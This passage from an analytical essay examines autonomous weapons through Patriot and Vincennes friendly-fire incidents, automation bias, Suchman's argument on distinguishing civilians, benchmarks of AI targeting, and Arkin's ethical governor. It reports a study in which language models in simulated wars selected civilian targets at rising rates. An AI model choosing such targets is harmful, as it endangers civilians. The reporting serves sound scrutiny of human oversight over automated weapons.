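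After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that targets could be checked again before it fired. According to Hawley's 2017 account, electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. He either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired automatically. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

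Hawley's 2007 paper and the Defense Science Board give a different version, in which Patriot classified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The difference matters because better recognition of aircraft would not prevent a launch at a target that doesn't exist.

The operating mode in the Tornado case is less clear. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests that they authorised it, but the Defense Science Board calls Patriot's operating procedure during the war "largely automatic".

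An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers made ready, because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The father of Nathan White, the pilot who died, had been a combat pilot himself and told reporters that he did not hold the soldiers responsible (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

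The Defense Science Board identified three wider problems. The encrypted identification system had worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The air-defence systems shared too little information. Patriot's software and procedures were much better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control.

Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 per cent, destroyed friendly aircraft. Those two losses amount to about one in every 20,000 coalition flights. The two rates differ so widely because nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

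### Losing the skill to overrule

The Air Force reacted to the second loss by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission would often have taken too long against a ballistic missile, but no more missiles came. The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended checking every aircraft's identification system after take-off and modifying the Tornado so that the cockpit would warn of every type of failure.

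Hawley doubts that adding a human supervisor achieves much by itself. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how operators could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at this. Someone who watches a machine work correctly for hours stops checking it closely. When something strange happens, they notice late and need more time to work out what the machine is doing before they step in. Over months and years, operators also get less practice at classifying tracks themselves, so they lose the skill needed to tell when the computer is wrong.

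The Army had made this worse by training crews with what its own board called "rote drills", teaching them to trust the system without question, and moving soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

Training may also have contributed. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in keeping track of aircraft had atrophied. Soldiers can lose skills this way without any automation, and more varied training should help.

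Hawley's evidence cannot fully separate these causes. He studied one weapon in one army, and he had long argued against using its automatic mode. But he had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper, so his criticism was not simply hindsight. A later test of improved Patriot software also produced similar mistakes far too often. Training for that test was also inadequate, so it could not show how well properly prepared supervisors would do. Experiments on automation bias can better isolate the effect of a computer's advice.

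Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because operators who insist on checking each missile may be overwhelmed if dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together. Distrusting a reliable machine can also kill people, so he wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check more closely.

### Dividing the work differently

Endsley's three levels of situational awareness (perception, understanding and projection) help to show where each failure occurred. If the psychological explanation of the Vincennes error is right, the crew's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 distorted their perception of its altitude, and the altitude they perceived then seemed to confirm that it would attack.

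In the Tornado case, the radar detected a real aircraft, but the software misclassified it as a missile, a second-level error, and the crew had little information to correct it with. In the F/A-18 case, according to Hawley's later account, the failure began with perception, because there was no missile. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready also failed at projection, because he did not foresee what Patriot would do next. Supervisors of automated weapons need to understand the weapon's state as well as the enemy's.

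The Vincennes case supports the view that machines may do better than frightened people. Software would not have been distracted by the gunboats or swayed by a colleague shouting that the aircraft was diving. But accurate tracking would not have been enough to decide whether to fire. Crowe pointed out that Aegis was not meant to identify types of aircraft, a job the Navy left to human judgement.

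The result would have depended on the rule someone gave the software. A rule against firing at climbing aircraft that sent civilian codes would have saved Flight 655, but it would also have given Iran an easy way to attack, since its military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and airline routes. A rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within ten miles would still have killed the 290 people on board.

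A more promising approach would have been to leave the decision with Rogers and use the computer to check his crew. A prominent warning that the aircraft was still climbing would have addressed the actual mistake. Crist and Crowe disagreed about whether this would have changed Rogers's mind.

The Patriot losses support a different worry, that a supervisor with seconds to act exercises little judgement. Requiring one more approval from the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have changed nothing, because they believed a missile was coming at them. In semi-automatic mode, a misunderstood order would not have led directly to the launch against the F/A-18, but an operator who trusted the false track might still have authorised it.

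A similar problem arose in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the nearby carrier Harry S. Truman and narrowly missed another. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, an account of the Navy's investigation, reports that commanders saw the danger too late to use "bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected safely, Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

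One response is to do more of the thinking beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents patients use to say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. Commanders and experts would study a fast weapon in slowed-down simulations and then authorise what it may do. This could have helped a great deal in the Tornado case, because planners had much longer than a minute to find out which anti-radiation missiles Iraq possessed and narrow the Patriot's criteria to match.

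It would have helped less with the F/A-18 unless someone had foreseen the interference. Requiring a second radar to confirm every track might have prevented that launch even if nobody had predicted the cause. But it would have delayed the response to real missiles, and many batteries lacked the communications to do it.

These incidents cannot show whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. They are well known because they ended in disaster, while cases in which a crew correctly overrules its computer seldom lead to a public inquiry. Comparing the death tolls doesn't help either, since Vincennes killed 290 people and Patriot killed three mainly because Vincennes hit an airliner and Patriot hit warplanes. In Iraq, an American pilot also made the reverse mistake, attacking a Patriot battery after taking it for an enemy one.

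## Telling civilians from fighters: Lucy Suchman's argument of 2016 and the replies

Aegis and Patriot had to sort aircraft and missiles, which differ in speed, height and the codes they transmit. A weapon that attacks people has much less information for telling targets apart. A fighter and a farmer may wear the same clothes, walk at the same pace and carry the same kind of rifle, and the law of war usually allows an attack only on the fighter.

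Lucy Suchman argued in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016) that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. Suchman is an anthropologist who spent twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto before moving to Lancaster University. She wrote the paper for a meeting of experts in Geneva, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

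### The premises

Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Military rules need interpretation. No order or law can describe every situation beforehand, so the people who follow it must judge how it applies to the one they are in.
2. Machines need conditions that somebody has specified in advance. Their designers must state unambiguously when they should act.
3. The law of war does not define a civilian in a way that a programmer could turn into code. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, essentially says that a civilian is anyone who is not a combatant.
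4. It is therefore doubtful that a weapon could lawfully select human targets by itself.

Suchman goes further and concludes that lethal autonomous weapons violate the law and that states should prohibit them. Suchman's premises support the doubt better than they support a ban. If nobody can write a general rule for recognising civilians, an army should not send the weapon where there are civilians, but this doesn't rule out using it where there are none. Suchman answers that the boundaries of combat zones are becoming too fluid for anyone to treat every human body inside them as a target. That was plausible after fifteen years of counter-insurgency in Afghanistan and Iraq. It fits less well with the war in Ukraine, where most civilians have left long stretches of the front, though some have stayed.

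Suchman limits the argument to human targets, including people inside buildings and vehicles. She leaves out defensive weapons that respond to unambiguous signals from an unmanned device that poses an imminent threat, which exempts Iron Dome when it shoots at rockets. The exemption is sensible, but it depends on the signals being unambiguous. In 2003, a Patriot computer classified a Tornado jet with two people inside as an unmanned missile. The argument does cover a Harpy that attacks a crewed radar, although the lack of a definition of a civilian matters much less there because a programmer can specify a radar signal very precisely.

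Suchman supports the premise about specification with a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas drew in 1985, when he was criticising the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Software is correct if it meets its specification, and reliable only if the specification also suits the conditions in which the software runs. The Patriot software that misclassified the Tornado may well have been correct in this sense, but its criteria were too broad for it to be reliable.

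Engineers can check correctness in simulations, but according to Suchman they can establish reliability only through repeated trials in realistic conditions or experience of real use, and neither is possible for complex weapons with deadly consequences. That was true of the missile shield, because nobody could stage a nuclear war to test it. It is less true of small drones, because an army could fly a thousand without warheads over a battlefield, record what each would have attacked and have people check the recordings.

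However, the results would soon go out of date. As Suchman points out, opponents in combat work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave. Fighters who learn that drones detect rifles may wrap their rifles in blankets. If engineers then retrain the software to detect long bundles, the drones may start attacking people carrying bedding.

### A surrender, a wound and a rifle

The premises are more plausible when applied to some people than to others. Suppose a drone with a camera encounters a surrendering soldier, another lying wounded, and a shopkeeper who carries a rifle for self-defence.

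A surrendering soldier is the easiest case for a machine to recognise. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must spare anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026), a reply in the Texas National Security Review to critics of autonomous weapons, stresses the word "clearly". The soldier must make the intention obvious, for example by dropping the rifle and raising both hands, so attackers do not have to guess it. Designers can specify such gestures, and Wood reports that some existing systems recognise them. The lack of a codable definition of a civilian does not matter here, because the person surrendering is a soldier.

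Unusual surrenders are harder for software to recognise. A soldier with a broken arm may raise only the other one. An infantryman would probably recognise this as a surrender at once, but software that detects surrender by two raised hands would miss it. The designers can add one-armed surrenders to the specification only if somebody thinks of them.

A wounded soldier gains protection only if the wound makes self-defence impossible, so one who keeps shooting with a shattered leg remains a lawful target. The law protects a soldier lying unconscious from wounds, but not one who is hiding or asleep, and the three may look the same from above. This supports Suchman's premise about interpretation. Designers could forbid a drone to attack anyone lying down, but that rule would also protect soldiers who lie down to shoot.

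Wood replies that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them when they decided, a principle from a war-crimes trial at Nuremberg. Infantry clearing a trench may have to spare a man they can hear screaming, while the pilot of a fast jet usually cannot know about him. The standard for an autonomous weapon would depend on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

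This is a fair account of the law, but it defends the use of small drones less well than the use of jets. The treaty protects people who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so a failure to notice is not always an excuse. A drone hovering ten metres above a trench may record a severed leg in high resolution. The commander would then struggle to argue that nobody could have known about the wound just because the software had no category for it.

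The example of the shopkeeper fits Suchman's argument best. In many civil wars, civilians carry the same rifles as fighters, and neither group wears a uniform. The definition of civilians as people who are not combatants includes no features that a programmer could set a weapon to detect.

Wood replies that the programmer may not need a definition. Attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The drone can therefore hold its fire until somebody without a uniform uses a weapon against soldiers or protected people. The software then has to work out only what the shopkeeper is doing, which a camera can sometimes show.

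Some ways of taking part in the fighting are very hard to detect. Wood mentions acting as a lookout, directing mortars by mobile phone and carrying supplies to fighters. A drone set to hold fire when in doubt would spare all these people. The army might lose a battle as a result, but it would not break the law. Attacking someone who only seems to be taking part would be a worse mistake. The shopkeeper might be aiming at looters, or at the unexplained drone overhead. A soldier on the street could look around for looters or shout a question.

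### Software that learns from examples

Engineers no longer write rules describing the shape of a rifle. They show a neural network thousands of labelled photographs, and a training program adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. The premise that machines need conditions specified in advance may therefore seem out of date.

Suchman addressed this in a footnote, writing that learning algorithms still depend on "specified data formats rather than open-ended horizons of input". Engineers decide what kind of data the software receives and, for a simple recogniser, which labels it can apply. A network that sorts camera images into "armed" and "unarmed" cannot use a rumour that the village has formed a night watch, because it receives only images.

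This was a good answer in 2016, but it applies less well to newer models that accept text and images and can answer questions their engineers never anticipated. A staff officer could type in the rumour, and the model could use it to interpret a picture of a man with a rifle. The model would still have only the information that people and sensors gave it, but that is largely true of soldiers too.

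A learned model avoids the need for advance specification but makes Parnas's problem worse. Engineers can check ordinary software against its written specification, but a learned model contains no written rule for what counts as a fighter, so they can only test it on more examples. How reliable those tests are depends on how well the examples match the place where the army will use the weapon.

### Whether the weapon has to make the distinction

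Some lawyers agree with part of Suchman's conclusion but do not think the problem is permanent. Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, separates observation and recognition from judgement based on situational awareness. Winter thought machines might already be better than people at observing and recognising, but their judgement was still much more limited. Because distinction requires both abilities, using autonomous weapons based on the technology of the time would be unlawful, though better machines could change that conclusion.

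Wood thinks critics like these demand more than the law does. The duty to distinguish civilians from fighters falls on the people who carry out attacks, and a bomb cannot tell them apart. Commanders may use a crude weapon where its crudeness will not cause unlawful harm, as they do with artillery.

Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city. Between five and ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, work there alongside the soldiers. The headquarters is so important that the law would permit an attack expected to kill up to twenty civilians. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers, whom it recognises by their uniforms, but only three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and must choose it over the bomb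 because attackers have to minimise civilian deaths.

One objection is that the bomb kills a cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone picks the cleaner out and shoots. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent and so cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. The person who launched it attacked a headquarters, as they would have if they had used the bomb.

This argument is persuasive for a building that the attacker could lawfully bomb, but the example has a flaw. The drone finds every soldier by uniform, so its unreliable weapon detector leads it to kill civilians without helping it find more soldiers. The duty to take precautions therefore seems to require the attacker to switch the detector off. The argument is also much weaker without a headquarters. If a commander sends drones to hunt individual fighters through a market, no building is the military target, so the attack discriminates only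 as well as the software does and Suchman's doubts apply almost in full.

Other defenders object to comparing machines with an ideal soldier. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges the idea that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller want researchers to break each legal duty into the tasks it involves and test both soldiers and machines on them. For example, before sparing a parked truck full of building supplies, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it is not carrying ammunition.

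In another of their examples, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. Exhausted or frightened soldiers might mistake the sickles for rifles. Trabucco and Heller cite experiments in which people who had a gun to use were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. They also note that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War.

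Suchman says that irregular warfare, noisy information networks and shorter decision times have made it harder for soldiers too to tell civilians from fighters. But the Gulf War figure does not measure how often soldiers make mistakes, because the Iraqis destroyed so few American vehicles that even a low rate of friendly fire would account for most of the losses. Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that nobody has yet done the research that would settle the comparison.

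### How errors add up in a crowd

Even reliable error rates would not be enough to decide where an army could use a weapon, because much depends on how many civilians are present, as in Thibeau's contrast between the Taiwan Strait and Tehran. Suppose that software detects 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilians.

| | City district | Front line |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters present | 100 | 9,000 |
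| Civilians present | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| Fighters flagged | 95 | 8,550 |
| Civilians flagged | 99 | 10 |
| Fighters as a share of everyone flagged | 49% | 99.9% |

The software is wrong about more than half of the people it flags in the city, but only one in 856 of those it flags at the front. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 for 99 per cent of the people it flags in the city to be fighters. Moving the weapon to the front raises the share of fighters above 99 per cent without any improvement in the software.

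The software has the same 1 per cent chance of mistaking a civilian for a fighter wherever it is used, whether the civilian is a farmer who has stayed at the front or a shopkeeper in the city. The front is a better place to use the weapon only because there are fewer civilians to endanger and more fighters to find.

A drone that circles for a day may also examine the same people repeatedly. If it checks every civilian in the city once an hour and its errors are independent, it will flag about 21 per cent of them at least once in 24 hours, or roughly 2,100 people. Designers could require several flags in a row before an attack, which would remove most random errors but not consistent ones, such as mistaking a cleaner's mop for a rifle every time.

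The same arithmetic applies to soldiers. A patrol that wrongly suspected one civilian in a hundred would have 99 false suspects in the same district. But the patrol could stop and question them, whereas a drone that carries only a warhead can act on a suspicion only by attacking.

### What current models can see

Suchman wrote in 2016 that AI had made no progress on situational awareness in unpredictable settings. She considered the problem unsolved at best and, in her view, unsolvable. The claim about progress is no longer true. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested general-purpose models on scenes relevant to target recognition. On one dataset, CLIP, an image model from 2021, scored at most 11 per cent, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, scored 63 and 65 per cent.

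Newer language models can sometimes recognise a harmless object and respond correctly. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) had language models command teams of defenders guarding a perimeter. In some of its examples, a low-cost model treated civilian camera drones as threats to intercept, while a more advanced model identified them as civilian and advised against wasting a defender on them.

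A weapon would have to tell civilians from fighters correctly almost every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently 18 models answered 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so these figures do not show how often models fail in general.

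Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects, and partly hidden objects repeatedly caused errors. These are serious weaknesses in a weapon that must work out where a half-hidden rifle is pointing. More reasoning did little to help. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses.

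These results almost reverse Winter's assessment in 2020, when perception looked easier than judgement. The general-purpose models of 2026 reason well about text but make most of their simple mistakes with pictures. A specialised recogniser may still beat them at a single task, such as finding tanks, but it would lack the broader understanding that the shopkeeper's case requires.

The results also support Parnas's worry about reliability in use. When one of the best models failed any question in a group of four close variants, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Success on one scene is therefore weak evidence of success on a nearly identical scene. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and repeating those questions would not correct the errors. Checking with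 a second model may not help much either, because different models often fail on the same question. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

Individuals answered the original version of each question correctly 91 per cent of the time, below the best models' single-try scores, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that too many people got wrong. But in the larger set the researchers started with, people did best on the visual questions, which were the hardest for the models.

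None of these visual tests measured whether models could tell civilians from fighters. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) used a military dataset but merged buses and tanks into a single "vehicle" class. A detector could get a perfect score on this test by completing only the first of the tasks that Trabucco and Heller list for the truck.

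*A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) tested five fairly small open models on recognising battlefield medical treatment, which could help a weapon identify the wounded. The models were right 67 to 85 per cent of the time and did worse when the treatment was only partly visible. The model that recognised the most treatments abstained in only 26 per cent of the cases where it should have. Another recognised 74 per cent of treatments and abstained correctly 93 per cent of the time. The second model would be the better basis for a weapon, since the law requires attackers to treat doubtful cases as civilians.

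### What current models can do with targeting law

Language models have also learned much about the rules. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested legal compliance in 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92 per cent, and newer models may do better. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 31 per cent. That gap matters for a drone that loses its radio link and must rely on the model it carries. Even the advanced models sometimes misjudged proportionality when they had to balance several military aims. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions based on US military doctrine, and their performance also varied substantially.

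A language model that answers questions about the law well can still make unlawful choices. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested language models in simulated conflicts. Every model selected some civilian targets, and the rate rose as the simulations went on. The choice of model was the main predictor of how risky the targeting was. The models were publicly available, and an army would presumably train and instruct its own more carefully.

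Written scenarios also make the task easier by supplying the facts. A prompt can state that a man has dropped his rifle and raised his hands, whereas a weapon would have to detect this with a moving camera, through smoke or leaves. A model might apply the rule on surrender correctly and still kill the man because it mistook the strap across his chest for a rifle.

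## A child scouting for fighters: legal permission and moral judgement

Even if engineers solved the recognition problem that worries Suchman, so that a weapon could always identify whom the law allows it to attack, it might still kill people whom hardly any soldier would kill. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre (2018) gives an example from his service as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan, before he led the Pentagon group that drafted American policy on autonomy in weapons.

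### The girl with the goats

In the spring of 2004, Scharre's sniper team climbed a mountain near the Pakistani border overnight to watch for Taliban fighters. After dawn a farmer spotted them. A girl of about five or six then came up from the village with two goats, walked a long loop around the team and kept glancing at them. The team heard chirping and assumed she was whistling to the goats. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. The Rangers won the firefight, but the noise brought out the whole village and they had to call for evacuation. They realised only later that the chirping came from a radio the girl was using to report their position.

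Scharre thinks the law of war would have allowed them to shoot her. It sets no minimum age for a target, and in his view she gave up a civilian's protection by spotting for the Taliban.

Nobody suggested shooting the girl, even when the team discussed afterwards what they would do differently, and no one had to cite the law or appeal to empathy. Scharre told an audience in 2018 that they thought they might catch the next civilian who came close and search for a radio, to find out whether the enemy had already heard about them or whether they had a couple of hours. He thinks a machine programmed to follow the law of war would have killed the girl.

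He contrasts this with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a satellite warning of five incoming American missiles, partly because a real attack would have been much larger. Petrov needed to understand the situation, whereas the Rangers needed moral discernment, which a better understanding of the situation would not have replaced. If they had recognised the radio at the time, the legal case for shooting the girl would have been stronger, but shooting her would have been just as wrong.

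Scharre's prediction about the machine is hasty, though. The law permits, but does not require, attacks on people who take part in the fighting. A machine would have killed the girl only if somebody had instructed it to attack everyone it legally could. It would also have had to recognise the radio, which the Rangers failed to do. With only the Rangers' evidence, a machine that treated people as civilians when in doubt should have held its fire.

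The Rangers also had a practical reason not to shoot, because a shot would have revealed their position to the whole valley. Scharre doesn't suggest this was why they held fire, but it makes the case a less pure test of moral judgement.

### Whether the law really allowed it

Several legal writers read the law as Scharre does. Opinio Juris' *Military Age Male Signature on Steroids?* (2012) accepts that an attacker may target a child who directly participates in hostilities, but adds that hostile intent without hostile acts is not enough. Pack's *Targeting Child Soldiers* (2016) surveys international law and concludes that attackers may treat children who take part in hostilities as they would treat adults.

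Heller cites guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that counts identifying targets for an armed force as direct participation in hostilities. Under this guidance, even children too young to be lawfully recruited may lose their protection from attack, and a person's mental ability to take responsibility for an act generally makes no difference. The girl's age could therefore excuse her completely morally without protecting her legally.

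Birhane (2021) agrees that children can lose protection but finds legal support for applying the tests to them differently. Birhane also asks whether attackers may use the same means against children as against adults. On such a view, a soldier might need stronger evidence before treating a five-year-old as a scout, or might have to try to capture her first.

If Birhane is right, the law was closer to the Rangers' moral judgement than Scharre suggests. But it would still permit killings that many soldiers would refuse to carry out, such as an attack on a sleeping conscript who poses no immediate danger.

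### Moral judgement and written rules

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot make such decisions well. They reason that good decisions in war require moral judgement, that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, and that a machine can only follow the rules it has. They add that a machine without moral judgement could not resist an immoral order as a soldier might.

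Heller replies that a weapon does not need its own morality. Programmers could build in the basic rules of the law of war so that no commander could override them. The weapon would then not attack anyone it had classified as a civilian. He thinks soldiers are much more likely to carry out unlawful orders than to disobey them, given how many civilians they deliberately kill each year.

This is a good reply about massacres, but it doesn't help the girl, because on Scharre's reading she had lost a civilian's protection. A programmer who had read Scharre's book could add a rule against attacking small children, but Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are worried about the cases that nobody has thought of. The next hard case might be a confused old man carrying a message for the fighters, or a teenager whose family they are holding hostage.

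Heller concedes that people sometimes judge better than machines. He discusses a Human Rights Watch example in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. He expects machines to be good at telling toy guns from real ones. But if the guns look real and nothing the mother shouts shows that it is a game, he thinks a soldier would be better than a machine at seeing that the children are playing.

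The premise that machines can only follow written rules has become much weaker since 2015. Language models learn from human writing, including moral arguments. A current model given a description of the girl would very probably advise against shooting her, although in 2023 Heller thought that giving a machine common sense was likely to take decades. But good advice about a famous example is weak evidence of good judgement in general, and language models have chosen civilian targets in simulated wars. The harder problem now is predicting which cases a model will get wrong.

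### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also object to using even a machine that never makes mistakes. They hold that a killer in war should act for the right reasons, for instance because the target threatens innocent people. A machine does not act for reasons at all, so they think something is wrong with its killings even when every target is legitimate. They compare the machine to a racist who joins the army to kill members of an ethnic group he hates, but shoots only lawful targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war.

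One reply is that ordinary soldiers often fail this standard too. Heller argues that in a firefight most simply want to survive, and that some who kill from a distance hardly think about it. He cites a drone pilot who compared killing people to "squashing an ant". Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, sees the machine's lack of emotion as an advantage, because anger and frustration cannot affect its decisions.

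These comparisons show that the standard is demanding, but it could still be correct, since many killings in war may fail to meet it and be wrong for that reason. A better reply is to ask who is harmed when the reasons are missing. A person in the line of fire has an overwhelming interest in whether the attacker has identified them correctly, but it is hard to see what interest they have in the attacker's thoughts. Part of the unease about the racist soldier probably comes from fear of what his hatred will lead him to do when nobody is watching, and a machine has no hatred to act on.

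The commander's reasons may also be enough. On this view, the weapon is a tool, and what matters is why the person sends it. Heller notes that even Robert Sparrow, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, accepts that one could see a robot as a tool an officer uses to try to kill someone. If the officer launches it to stop an attack on a town, there is a good reason for the killing.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser do not treat acting for the right reasons as an absolute requirement. They allow that cutting civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh the machine's lack of such reasons. Their argument therefore gives a reason to prefer soldiers if the results would be about the same, but it would not justify a ban on weapons that saved thousands of lives.

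### A human decision for each killing

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a person must make the decision to kill. He says people partly set the value of a life and the value of a military aim by judging particular cases, so these are not fixed quantities that a programmer can look up. An autonomous weapon kills without anyone judging the case. The ICRC has a related worry that someone who activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, where or when, and so arguably does not intend each attack.

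Heller answers that the person who decides what kinds of target the weapon will attack has decided to kill. Armed forces have also long attacked without choosing individual targets. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it. In barrage fire, gunners fill an area with shells without aiming at anyone in particular. Anyone who insists on a separate human decision for every death has to condemn these practices too.

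The torpedo comparison works because nearly everything that fits the description "submarine", apart from friendly submarines, is something the commander wants to attack. But the description "person reporting our position to the enemy" fits the girl, and a commander who ordered attacks on enemy scouts might be horrified to learn that the order covered her.

This suggests a more modest version of Asaro's requirement. A new human decision is valuable where the commander's description of the target is likely to include people the commander would not want to kill. A description used in a village will often include such people, though one used in the deep ocean rarely will.

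### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, objected to machines deciding to kill people, however accurate the machines were. He thought that every person has a dignity that others must respect even in war, and that a machine treats a human target as an object to process. He wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision". By this reasoning, a killing by machine wrongs the victim even if a soldier could lawfully have fired the same shot.

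Heller replies that most modern killing is just as impersonal. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the people below as individuals. Most people killed by American drones, he says, died in "signature strikes", which target groups of unidentified men because their behaviour fits a pattern. The victims of a missile cannot tell whether a person or a program chose them. Some might prefer an accurate machine to a soldier with a bayonet or a flamethrower.

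The comparison shows that autonomous weapons are not uniquely undignified, but a critic could object to both autonomous weapons and signature strikes on grounds of dignity. Heller accepts that nobody can refute the underlying belief that machine killing is dehumanising and that avoiding this matters more than avoiding mistaken deaths.

Scharre's case gives some reason to doubt that human deliberation makes a killing more dignified. If a Ranger had studied the girl through a rifle scope, thought carefully about the value of her life and then shot her, her death would hardly have been more dignified than if a machine had killed her. The important thing for her was that the people watching were not going to shoot.

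### Mercy

Soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. Critics of autonomous weapons think this is one of the few humane things in war and will disappear if machines do the killing. Heyns thought the most offensive part of being killed by a machine was losing any hope of mercy. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus wants to protect a soldier's freedom not to pull the trigger.

Heller's answer draws on a story from Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War. British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed. They decided to scare him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that a spared soldier may go on to kill others. The Rangers ran a similar risk by letting the girl leave, although they did not yet know about the radio.

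He also argues that mercy saves few people. In Vietnam, about 90 per cent of American soldiers in combat fired at the enemy. According to one estimate he cites, 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification, which compassion cannot prevent. In 2023, a project that monitors mass killing listed 20 places where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

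These figures prove less than Heller suggests. A soldier who fires in one battle may still spare someone in the next, so the Vietnam figure doesn't measure mercy. The figure for mass killing shows how cruel people can be, but a militia that wants to massacre civilians could program machines to do so without hesitation. Replacing cruel soldiers with machines helps only if the people who program the machines are less cruel. The estimate about misidentification is much stronger evidence. If it is roughly right, weapons that recognised people more accurately could save far more civilians than mercy does.

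The girl was protected because the Rangers never regarded her as a possible target. This was not quite mercy, since they had not aimed at her and then relented. A machine could match that result without feeling anything if its instructions excluded her as a target.

### How Arkin's ethical governor works

Arkin tried to build such limits into software. His "ethical governor", which he describes in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It does not pick targets. Other software proposes an attack, and the governor checks the proposal before the weapon can fire:

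1. It turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into statements it can test, such as "this is a tank" and "this is inside the permitted area".
2. It compares the attack with every prohibition, drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack breaks even one, the governor blocks it.
3. It looks for an obligation, meaning an instruction that requires an attack on this kind of target. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
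4. It estimates the collateral damage, the harm to civilians and their property, for different weapons and ways of using them. It looks for an option that would destroy the target with acceptable harm. If there is none, it blocks the attack.

The weapon may fire only if O ≥ 1, F = 0 and C ≤ L, where O is the number of obligations that call for the attack, F is the number of prohibitions it breaks, C is the expected civilian harm and L is the most harm acceptable for this target. The third step makes the governor stricter than the law, because a lawful target is not enough to permit an attack.

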